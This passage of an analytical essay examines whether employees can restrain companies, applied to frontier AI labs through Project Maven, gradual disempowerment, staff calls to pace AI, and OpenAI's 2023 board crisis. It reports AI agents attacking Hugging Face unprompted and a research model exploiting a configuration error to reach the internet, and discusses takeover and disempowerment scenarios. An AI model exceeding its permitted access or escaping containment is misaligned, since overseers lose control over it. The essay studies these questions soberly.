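3. Companies are more capable than individuals, so they will take control of the future, either quickly or by accumulating resources.
4. The future will therefore very likely be bad.

Grace accepted that this describes real problems with companies, but hardly anyone believes that companies will end humanity. If the conclusion is wrong about companies, at least one premise must fail for them, and anyone applying the argument to AI has to explain why that premise holds there. Grace suggested that the argument may fail for companies because they are too stupid, too incoherent, or restrained by the humans in them. She considered existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but saw no good case that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely.

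Governments may be a better comparison than corporations. The post *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues, in reply to Grace, that the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company, and that the greatest dangers should come from the most powerful organisations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them. Some companies might have done the same if governments had let them, so companies' better record may be partly due to governments restraining them. Governments also have human staff, and officials and soldiers have carried out many atrocities, so having people in an organisation is not enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

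Miles and Arbital mainly reject the third premise, because they think companies lack the ability to take over. Replacing a company's staff with AI of ordinary human ability would matter little if that were the only reason companies haven't taken over, but it could be dangerous if human reluctance is also part of the reason.

Arbital gives some support to the idea that staff reluctance matters, noting that even tobacco companies consist of people who might balk at being turned into paperclips, a standard example of an AI goal taken to an absurd extreme. But that reluctance only protects people from plans that would also destroy the staff, and tobacco companies never had much trouble finding people to sell cigarettes.

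### What refusal can stop

Employees who object to a plan can refuse to work on it, leave, strike, or leak it. How well this works depends on how many people the company needs and how easily it can replace them. Suppose each person a company asks has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that a plan goes ahead if one unfilled post is enough to stop it. In the last column, each person involved instead has a 5 per cent chance of leaking.

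| People needed | Goes ahead if nobody is replaceable | Goes ahead if managers can try two replacements for each post | At least one person leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 99% | 92% |
| 5 | 77% | 99.9% | 23% |

If a company depends on 50 people it cannot replace, even a small minority of them can block most of what they won't accept. If it can easily replace them, their refusals hardly matter. They can still leak information, though, and firing the person who leaked it does not make it secret again. Automation that cuts the number of people from 50 to five weakens both restraints, because fewer people are left who might refuse or leak.

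Real refusals are not independent. One objector may persuade others, as in the Denver charity, and managers may choose people they expect to cooperate. Experienced staff are also harder to replace than the table's third column assumes. Kuipers noted that most of a company's knowledge is in its members' minds and skills, so people who leave take some of it with them.

### Project Maven

Google's work for the American military is a well-known test of what staff can achieve. In 2017 the company joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. After the work became public in early 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Separately, nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win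 sensitive government work.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

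Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so fewer than one in twenty had signed the letter. Google's members did not unanimously reject the work, since the managers who took the contract had wanted it. The protest shows that a determined minority could overrule senior managers, at least when its members had scarce skills and the contract was small. According to press reports, Maven was initially worth no more than about $15 million to Google, although internal emails suggested that it could grow to $250 million a year.

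Google's staff got the company to leave Maven, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. One of them, Palantir, won a contract in 2024 worth up to $480 million for a later version of the system. Anyone at Google who had said "if we do not do it, someone else will" would have been right about the project as a whole, although Google's departure may have delayed it.

The change at Google did not last either. In February 2025 the company removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. It now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Google had also become less tolerant of protests by then, and in 2024 it dismissed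 about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a similar idea to society as a whole. They call the danger *gradual disempowerment*, meaning that people could lose their influence a little at a time, without any AI system planning to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

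1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all these roles, including making decisions.
3. Organisations that keep using people fall behind those that switch.
4. As they switch, organisations lose a practical reason to care what people want.
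5. Formal controls, such as voting and consumer choice, weaken too, because people have less money and understand less of what is happening.
6. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can pay for political influence and shape public opinion.
7. People eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process.

States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent for the fourth step. A government that depends less on taxing its citizens has less reason to keep them productive and content. But Norway is rich in oil and democratic, so the effect is not inevitable.

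The third step resembles a race in which firms cut safety to keep up with their rivals, except that here they cut staff. Each company might prefer an economy in which people keep their jobs, but would automate because its rivals do, so the result would be conditionally accepted.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the loss of bargaining power. In the model, an AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as it stops depending on them. People then keep what they had if the AI can get everything it wants without taking their resources, but they lose out if it can outbid them for land, energy and materials. Human control over chips and data centres would preserve some of the dependence. The model can also describe the relationship between a small group of people who control AI and everyone else, where the outcome depends partly on how much the group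 cares about the others.

### How much work AI companies have handed over

AI companies are an early test of how far this process has gone. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code accepted into the company's own software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Under Anthropic's definition, people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

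The two figures measure different things, since an engineer can decide everything a program should do and leave Claude to write it. Both come from Anthropic, which also used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude was leading. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in showing how useful AI is, and outsiders cannot easily check either figure.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

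None of these figures measures how much leverage the remaining staff have. A company might use AI to produce five times as much code with the same engineers and still be unable to operate if they left. Their threat to leave stops being effective only when the company could continue without them. Staff at OpenAI evidently had leverage in 2023, when most of them threatened to resign. A better measure would be how many people would have to refuse before a project stopped, and how long the company would need to replace them.

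### Owners, voters and courts

Critics of the argument for gradual disempowerment point out that employees are not the only people with power over a company. The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that some would still own capital and receive a large income from it. It claims more broadly that the convincing versions of the argument depend on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over the rest. This is a strong objection to the idea that *everyone* would lose control, but it gives little reason to think that people who own nothing would keep any, and the post predicts that the owners would be a small fraction of humanity.

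Legal ownership may not bring control. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. But British monarchs did not give up their power willingly. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and executed Charles I, and James II fled after an invasion. Owners who saw they were losing control would probably resist too, and they would have their own AI advisers.

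People would also still be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of company for AI agents, the "A-corp", and considers the objection that A-corps would gradually take over the economy. It replies that people would keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could share out the gains through tax credits or a universal basic income. The treatment of pensioners is some evidence for this view. Most no longer work, but governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. There are other reasons for this spending, however, since pensioners have working relatives and everyone else expects to grow old. Nobody knows whether governments would be as generous if hardly anyone worked.

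In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although new technologies have often provoked organised resistance. People might react to what they expect AI to do long before it happens. Given his historical examples, resistance seems likely, but they cannot show that it would succeed. Strikes, for instance, would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work.

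Courts can still punish directors and owners for what an automated company does. Investigators would have fewer human witnesses than they had in the General Motors case, but they might have better records. If the law required companies to keep their AI agents' messages and instructions, investigators might find out much sooner who had ordered what.

### AI workers that refuse

Developers could also train AI to refuse some of the things that a conscientious employee would refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, adopts this idea. It says that people trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that replacing those helpers with AI could remove an important check. Claude is therefore meant to refuse to help with such attempts, even if Anthropic asks.

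This would restore only part of what human staff can do. The constitution tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing, at least for now, and not to resist correction or retraining. One reason is that an AI that leaked secrets or resisted its developer whenever it disagreed could do great harm if its judgment was poor. As a result, Claude can refuse to do something, but it has no real equivalent of a leak or a strike.

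Copies of one model are also less independent than human employees. Among 50 people with different backgrounds and consciences, one may be troubled by a request that the other 49 accept. Fifty copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake, and someone who finds a way to persuade one copy can probably persuade them all. Even if one refuses, that isn't enough to stop the work if the others can carry on, as some of the AI teams did when they ignored members that objected.

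A shared disposition to refuse can also be an advantage. If every copy refuses a request, managers cannot keep asking until one agrees, as they can with human applicants. They would have to retrain the model or switch to one that complies. Retraining is easiest for the company that built the model, so trained refusal restrains an AI company's customers more than the company. Outside testers could check whether each new version still refuses before the company uses it.

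## Whether AI companies do what their own people reject

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, still depend on thousands of people who could refuse to do the work. During 2026 many of these people, including some who run the companies, said publicly that AI was advancing too fast or might soon be, but most of them kept working on it. The outcome at issue is the pace of development, since someone can think AI is well worth building and still object to the speed. Whether the companies were doing what their own people reject depends on what those people would have chosen instead, and on whether one company could have chosen it alone.

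### What AI staff asked for in July 2026

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to back international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that no company could be expected to do this by itself, because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

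AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country or worldwide build AI above a given level of capability. The statement's signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to do this. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, although Gold, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported the statement as a call for a slowdown. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed it and wrote that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI development.

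In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi praised this wording because it let people sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. A signature is therefore poor evidence that the person rejected the pace in July. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no one is willing to leave unilaterally, which is close to a definition of a conditionally accepted outcome.

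John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. People who had kept their worries private could now see how many colleagues shared them, and that those colleagues knew this too.

### Who signed

The statement had 1,134 signatures on the day of its release (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 when thezvi wrote about it a day later. The table gives Andrew Trask's count from the evening of the release, which thezvi reproduced. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

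| Company | Staff | Signatories | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect guide to who works at a company. Some of the 199 may work elsewhere in Google, which would make the share at Google DeepMind even lower.

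Senior people were much more likely to sign. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Among the leading companies, thezvi found only Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously missing.

The overall share is similar to that of Google staff who signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven. But the Google staff were opposing their managers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so their staff risked less by signing. Managers at other companies were less supportive. Meta declined to comment to Gold, and Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

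More than nine in ten employees did not sign, even at Anthropic. Some of them presumably disagreed, but others may have wanted a stronger demand, disliked petitions or not heard about this one in time. The signatures therefore give a rough minimum for how many staff shared the concern, but little idea of how many more did.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on vast amounts of data. According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he had moved to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious. He still thought its efforts were genuine, but believed no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government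 intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also rejected the replacement argument. His post, quoted in Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), challenged other researchers to consider whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

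In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who stayed at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought the danger from current models was low, but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for ensuring that an AI more capable than people would obey its creators.

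The Irish Times carried a New York Times report on the reaction inside the companies, based on accounts from a dozen employees. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. The people in the chat evidently knew one another's views, which is hard to reconcile with pluralistic ignorance among them. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, told the New York Times that staff had kept quiet in public for fear of seeming too alarmist. Six of the employees said some of their colleagues were now urging executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards.

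A dozen employees are a small sample, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to reporters. But by November the disagreement had evidently deepened. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

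If executives want the current pace and their staff do not, this is an ordinary conflict, like a lay-off, and none of the three grades of non-endorsement applies. Microsoft seems to have such a conflict. According to Mint's *Microsoft buyouts*, a group of current and former employees wrote to management that autumn to object to its "speed-at-all-costs" approach to AI. Their concerns were largely workloads, job security and being made to use AI. The frontier AI companies are unusual because their executives also say the pace is too fast.

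### What the chief executives said

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

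Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. But he did not propose to halt training, and his plan's limits on the rate of progress depended on other companies and on governments.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to The Irish Times. He then publicly agreed with Amodei and said that pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal.

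Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not slow development, and it might not make the models much safer, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

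There are reasons to doubt these statements. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and calling their technology dangerously powerful also advertises it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* notes that some readers thought Amodei's essay was a marketing ploy, while others thought pacing did not go nearly far enough. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work. Coxon's statement is more credible than theirs in one respect, because he gave up shares in Anthropic by leaving when he did.

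But the executives have kept asking for rules that would bind their own companies. On 30 November Amodei called for the American government to have the power to temporarily halt development of dangerous models, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. These calls are some evidence that the executives mean what they say, although such rules could also burden smaller competitors.

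None of these companies could simply choose a joint slowdown. Two people told The New York Times that the companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed with each other to pause. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

### The argument for staying at the front

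Many people who fear AI build it because they think a careful company in the lead is better than the alternative. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a full account of this view. It can be set out as follows:

1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so someone will build it even if a particular careful company does not.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how its developers train, test and guard it.
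3. A careful company will make safer systems than the companies that would otherwise take its place.
4. It can also make its rivals more careful, because they copy its safety techniques and compete for staff and customers who value safety.
5. It has more influence of this kind when it is in the lead.
6. Leading also speeds up the whole field, but this does less harm than the company's influence does good.
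7. A careful company should therefore build powerful AI and try to stay at the front.

As evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices led them to choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. This is plausible, but it is the impression of one person with a stake in the claim, and a company can take an interest in a safety practice without adopting it.

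Applied to a whole company, the replacement argument is convincing about whether someone will build powerful AI, but less so about when. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google would still be building AI, but perhaps with less urgency. Someone who objects to the pace can accept that AI is coming anyway and still hold that each additional competitor brings it sooner.

If three companies each believe that they are the careful one, each will hurry to stay ahead of the other two. Coxon described Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first" because its people believe that no one else will act responsibly. He also warned that people were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster. The belief can be dangerous even when it is true, because a company that really is more careful than its rivals may have to give up some of that care to keep up.

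Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field and calls this a "real tension". Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on how much the company's presence raises the risk of a catastrophe and how much its influence lowers it, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the risk would be 20 per cent without the careful company, and the company's influence removes a quarter of whatever risk there is. If its presence does not speed up the race, the risk falls to 15 per cent. But if the extra competition alone would raise the risk to 28 per cent, removing a quarter of that leaves 21 per cent, and the world would be slightly safer without the company. In this example, the company does good only if the risk before its influence is counted stays below about 27 per cent.

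Taking part in AI development is also different from leading it. Amodei says in a footnote that a careful company still has some influence on the others without leading. It could therefore fall back a little and keep part of the benefit while putting less pressure on its rivals. He would answer that falling back is also dangerous, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a reason for American companies as a group to stay ahead of China, but it does not settle which of them should lead or how large a lead they need.

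Even if the argument is sound, people who accept it may not like the pace. They endorse what their company does given what its rivals do, but many would choose a slower pace if they could decide for every company.

### Who joins and who leaves

Current employees' views are a biased guide to what people who work on AI think, because those who object most may have left or never applied. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this as a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations that suit them, organisations hire applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Over time an organisation's members become more alike, even if nobody in it changes their mind.

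An invented example shows how quickly staff turnover can reduce dissent. A company has 1,000 staff, of whom 400 object to its pace. Each year 30 per cent of the objectors leave, compared with 10 per cent of the others, and only one in five of the replacements objects. The share of objectors falls from 40 per cent to about 32 per cent after one year and 21 per cent after three. A survey at that point would make it look as if the company had persuaded the objectors, although the fall came entirely from turnover.

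Coxon's career fits the first and last stages of Schneider's cycle. He chose Anthropic for its caution and left after four months because it was not cautious enough for him. His departure removed one objector from the staff without changing anyone's opinion.

Selection can also bring people who worry about risk into AI companies. Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. If so, the company attracts worried people who accept the argument for staying at the front of AI development, while equally worried people who reject it go elsewhere. This may partly explain why Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* at three times the rate of OpenAI's, though the signature of Anthropic's chief executive probably helped too.

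Employees who don't endorse their company's work may stay because they need the salary, are waiting for shares or hope to change the company from within. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, has encouraged AI staff who stay to ask how they can use their leverage. But if most objectors leave, the company's conduct will come to match the wishes of its remaining members even though that conduct hasn't changed.

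### A withdrawn pledge and several pauses

The companies' actions in 2026 are mixed evidence of what their leaders want. In February Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models. According to The Korea Times, it argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. Anthropic thus used the argument for staying at the front to drop a commitment that would have applied whatever rivals did. The change is equally consistent with a company that accepts the pace of development only because of its competitors and with one that wants to carry on anyway and uses competition as a justification.

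OpenAI stopped training several times. By early September it had halted training of its latest models for two weeks. Later that month one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause it used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that outside evaluators had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified its repairs.

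The September pause is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders disliked the pace, because a company that wanted to go as fast as possible might also stop for 11 days to repair a leak. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is stronger evidence, because OpenAI held back a product it had already built and staff objections evidently contributed to the decision.

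Anthropic went furthest towards slowing down without an emergency. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

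Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is small compared with how much Anthropic has accelerated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data that autumn and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a company that did nothing for six weeks would still achieve in the other 46 weeks of the year what would previously have taken 92. And Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of one model.

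The delay does show that a leading company could exercise some restraint on its own without losing investors' support. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion, and its share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. The rise may have had other causes, as the shares had fallen the week before and Reuters was reporting that Anthropic planned an announcement about encryption. Still, the case is a counterexample to any executive's claim that investors would never tolerate a delay of a few weeks.

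### Which grade fits

The fast pace of AI development is deliberate, because the companies employ whole teams to make their models more capable as quickly as they can. Some people on those teams may not have foreseen how fast AI would advance once it began to help with the research, but they were still aiming for faster progress.

The evidence also doesn't show that members unanimously reject what their company does. For that, everyone at the company would have to prefer an alternative it could have chosen by itself, such as a long pause whatever its rivals did. Some employees want their companies to stop training new models. But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and anyone who accepts the argument for staying at the front would also reject a long pause by their company alone. Everyone might have preferred a shorter delay, like the one Anthropic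 eventually chose, but nobody has asked them whether they did.

The evidence best supports the middle grade, conditional acceptance, and only for some of the people involved. Amodei and Altman have said that they want AI to advance more slowly and that they would slow down if their rivals did too, yet their companies have mostly kept going. If they are sincere, they accept the pace only conditionally, and the same is probably true of signatories such as Gao who describe a race that nobody will quit on their own. Their response to a binding limit on every company would test their sincerity. The great majority of staff neither signed the statement nor spoke to reporters, so there is too little evidence to assign them any grade.

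## Mission boards and trusts at OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected commercial pressure and designed their companies' legal structures to resist it. Each company gave power to a *mission guardian*, a board, trust or foundation that may override investors to protect a company's stated social purpose from amoral drift.

Hart and Zingales had suggested similar remedies for founders who want to keep a company clean. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), these remedies included a protective clause in the company's charter, shares with extra votes, and an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. Each takes power from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI relied mainly on a foundation-style board, while Anthropic now has a version of each remedy.

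### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, chose their own successors and owed their duty to the mission. OpenAI capped investors' returns (at 100 times their money for the earliest) and advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $10 billion in early 2023 but had no seat on the board.

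No investor could vote these directors out, so they were formally about as independent as a board can be. By November 2023 there were six. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (who chaired the board) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The others were Adam D'Angelo (who ran the website Quora), Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher) and Tasha McCauley (an entrepreneur).

### Five days in November

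On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the directors' decision was not a response to malfeasance or to OpenAI's financial or safety practices. Staff still did not know why the directors had removed Altman.

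On Sunday Altman came to the office on a visitor's badge to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter report that 700 of the 770 employees made this threat. Sutskever also signed the letter, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

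Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement under which Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would return to the board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman also accepted an investigation, and he regained his board seat when it ended in March 2024.

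### Who won

The directors failed to keep OpenAI going under a different chief executive. Altman's supporters got most of what they wanted, although he lost his board seat for four months. Microsoft kept its supplier and its investment without having to hire OpenAI's entire staff, and soon gained a non-voting observer on the board. The agreement was probably nobody's first choice on Friday, but most members clearly preferred it to the dismissal, so it was not an outcome that every member rejected.

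A mass move of staff to Microsoft would have come closer to an outcome that no member would endorse. OpenAI's investors would have lost nearly everything, and its staff would have lost the value of their shares unless Microsoft compensated them. But according to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If any director really preferred that to Altman's return, then not everyone involved would have rejected even OpenAI's collapse.

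The week also showed that legal authority can be separate from control. Four of the board's six votes were enough for the nonprofit to dismiss Altman, but the decision was reversed in less than a week. In Means's sense, Altman, the staff and Microsoft controlled OpenAI that November, although none of them had the legal right to choose its board.

It is less clear whether the directors were defending OpenAI's mission. Fried and Reiter think the directors dismissed Altman apparently in part for safety reasons. But the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the decision arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two explanations are compatible to some extent, since directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them will struggle to protect any mission. Still, the dismissal in November 2023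 mainly tested whether directors could remove a chief executive they distrusted, and only indirectly whether they could choose safety over profit.

### Staff and partners with a share in the profits

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains the directors' defeat by pointing to people the structure had not been designed to resist. It calls them *superstakeholders*, meaning stakeholders such as employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in a startup's future profits. The argument runs roughly as follows:

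1. Traditional theory treats profit-seeking shareholders as the main threat to a company's social mission.
2. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore limited what shareholders could do.
3. AI companies depend unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on the money and computers of large technology companies.
4. They pay for both partly with a share of their future profits.
5. The researchers and technology companies therefore want higher profits, and can threaten to withdraw something the company cannot replace.
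6. Limiting shareholders' votes does nothing to prevent this, so the company will still drift towards maximising profit.

OpenAI fits this description well. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Many employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft's job offer then made signing the letter much safer, because employees could leave OpenAI without becoming unemployed.

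However, money may not have been the staff's main motive. They also had reason to be loyal to Altman and angry at a board that would not explain itself. Some may have signed because nearly everyone else had. The letter is good evidence that staff can overrule a board, but it cannot show how many would have signed if they had owned no shares.

Staff paid in shares do not always push for profit. Some signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and some objected to releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. But employees risked little by signing a statement that management supported, whereas the dismissal threatened the value of everything they owned in the company. The superstakeholder theory is therefore most convincing when a decision puts the whole company at risk, and weaker as a prediction about smaller sacrifices, such as delaying a product by a few weeks.

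The law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), published two weeks after Altman's return. The later analysis adds a more specific remedy, paying attention to everyone who holds equity, not only traditional shareholders. One company would find this difficult to do alone, because if it paid researchers a fixed salary while its rivals offered shares, it would lose many of the people it needed.

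### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of doing too much

Critics usually argue that mission guardians will do too little, because they have no incentive to resist founders, investors and staff. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors cannot remove them, and the guardians lose no money if their decisions damage the company. They may therefore cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", harming both the investors and the mission.

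The mission boards and trusts at OpenAI and Anthropic have a precedent in the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about two decades, Unilever and the directors settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they considered sales there inconsistent with the mission.

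Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, some customers began boycotts, and the directors and Unilever fought in court. The directors had tried to stop the sales by letting a temporary licence run out. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli company a permanent right to sell the ice cream, including in the territories Israel controls. Unilever separated from its ice-cream businesses in 2025.

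Fried and Reiter also point out that Unilever's chief executive resigned and that the company lost billions in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was ever worth. But investors also reacted badly to Unilever's failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in early 2022, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss the guardians caused.

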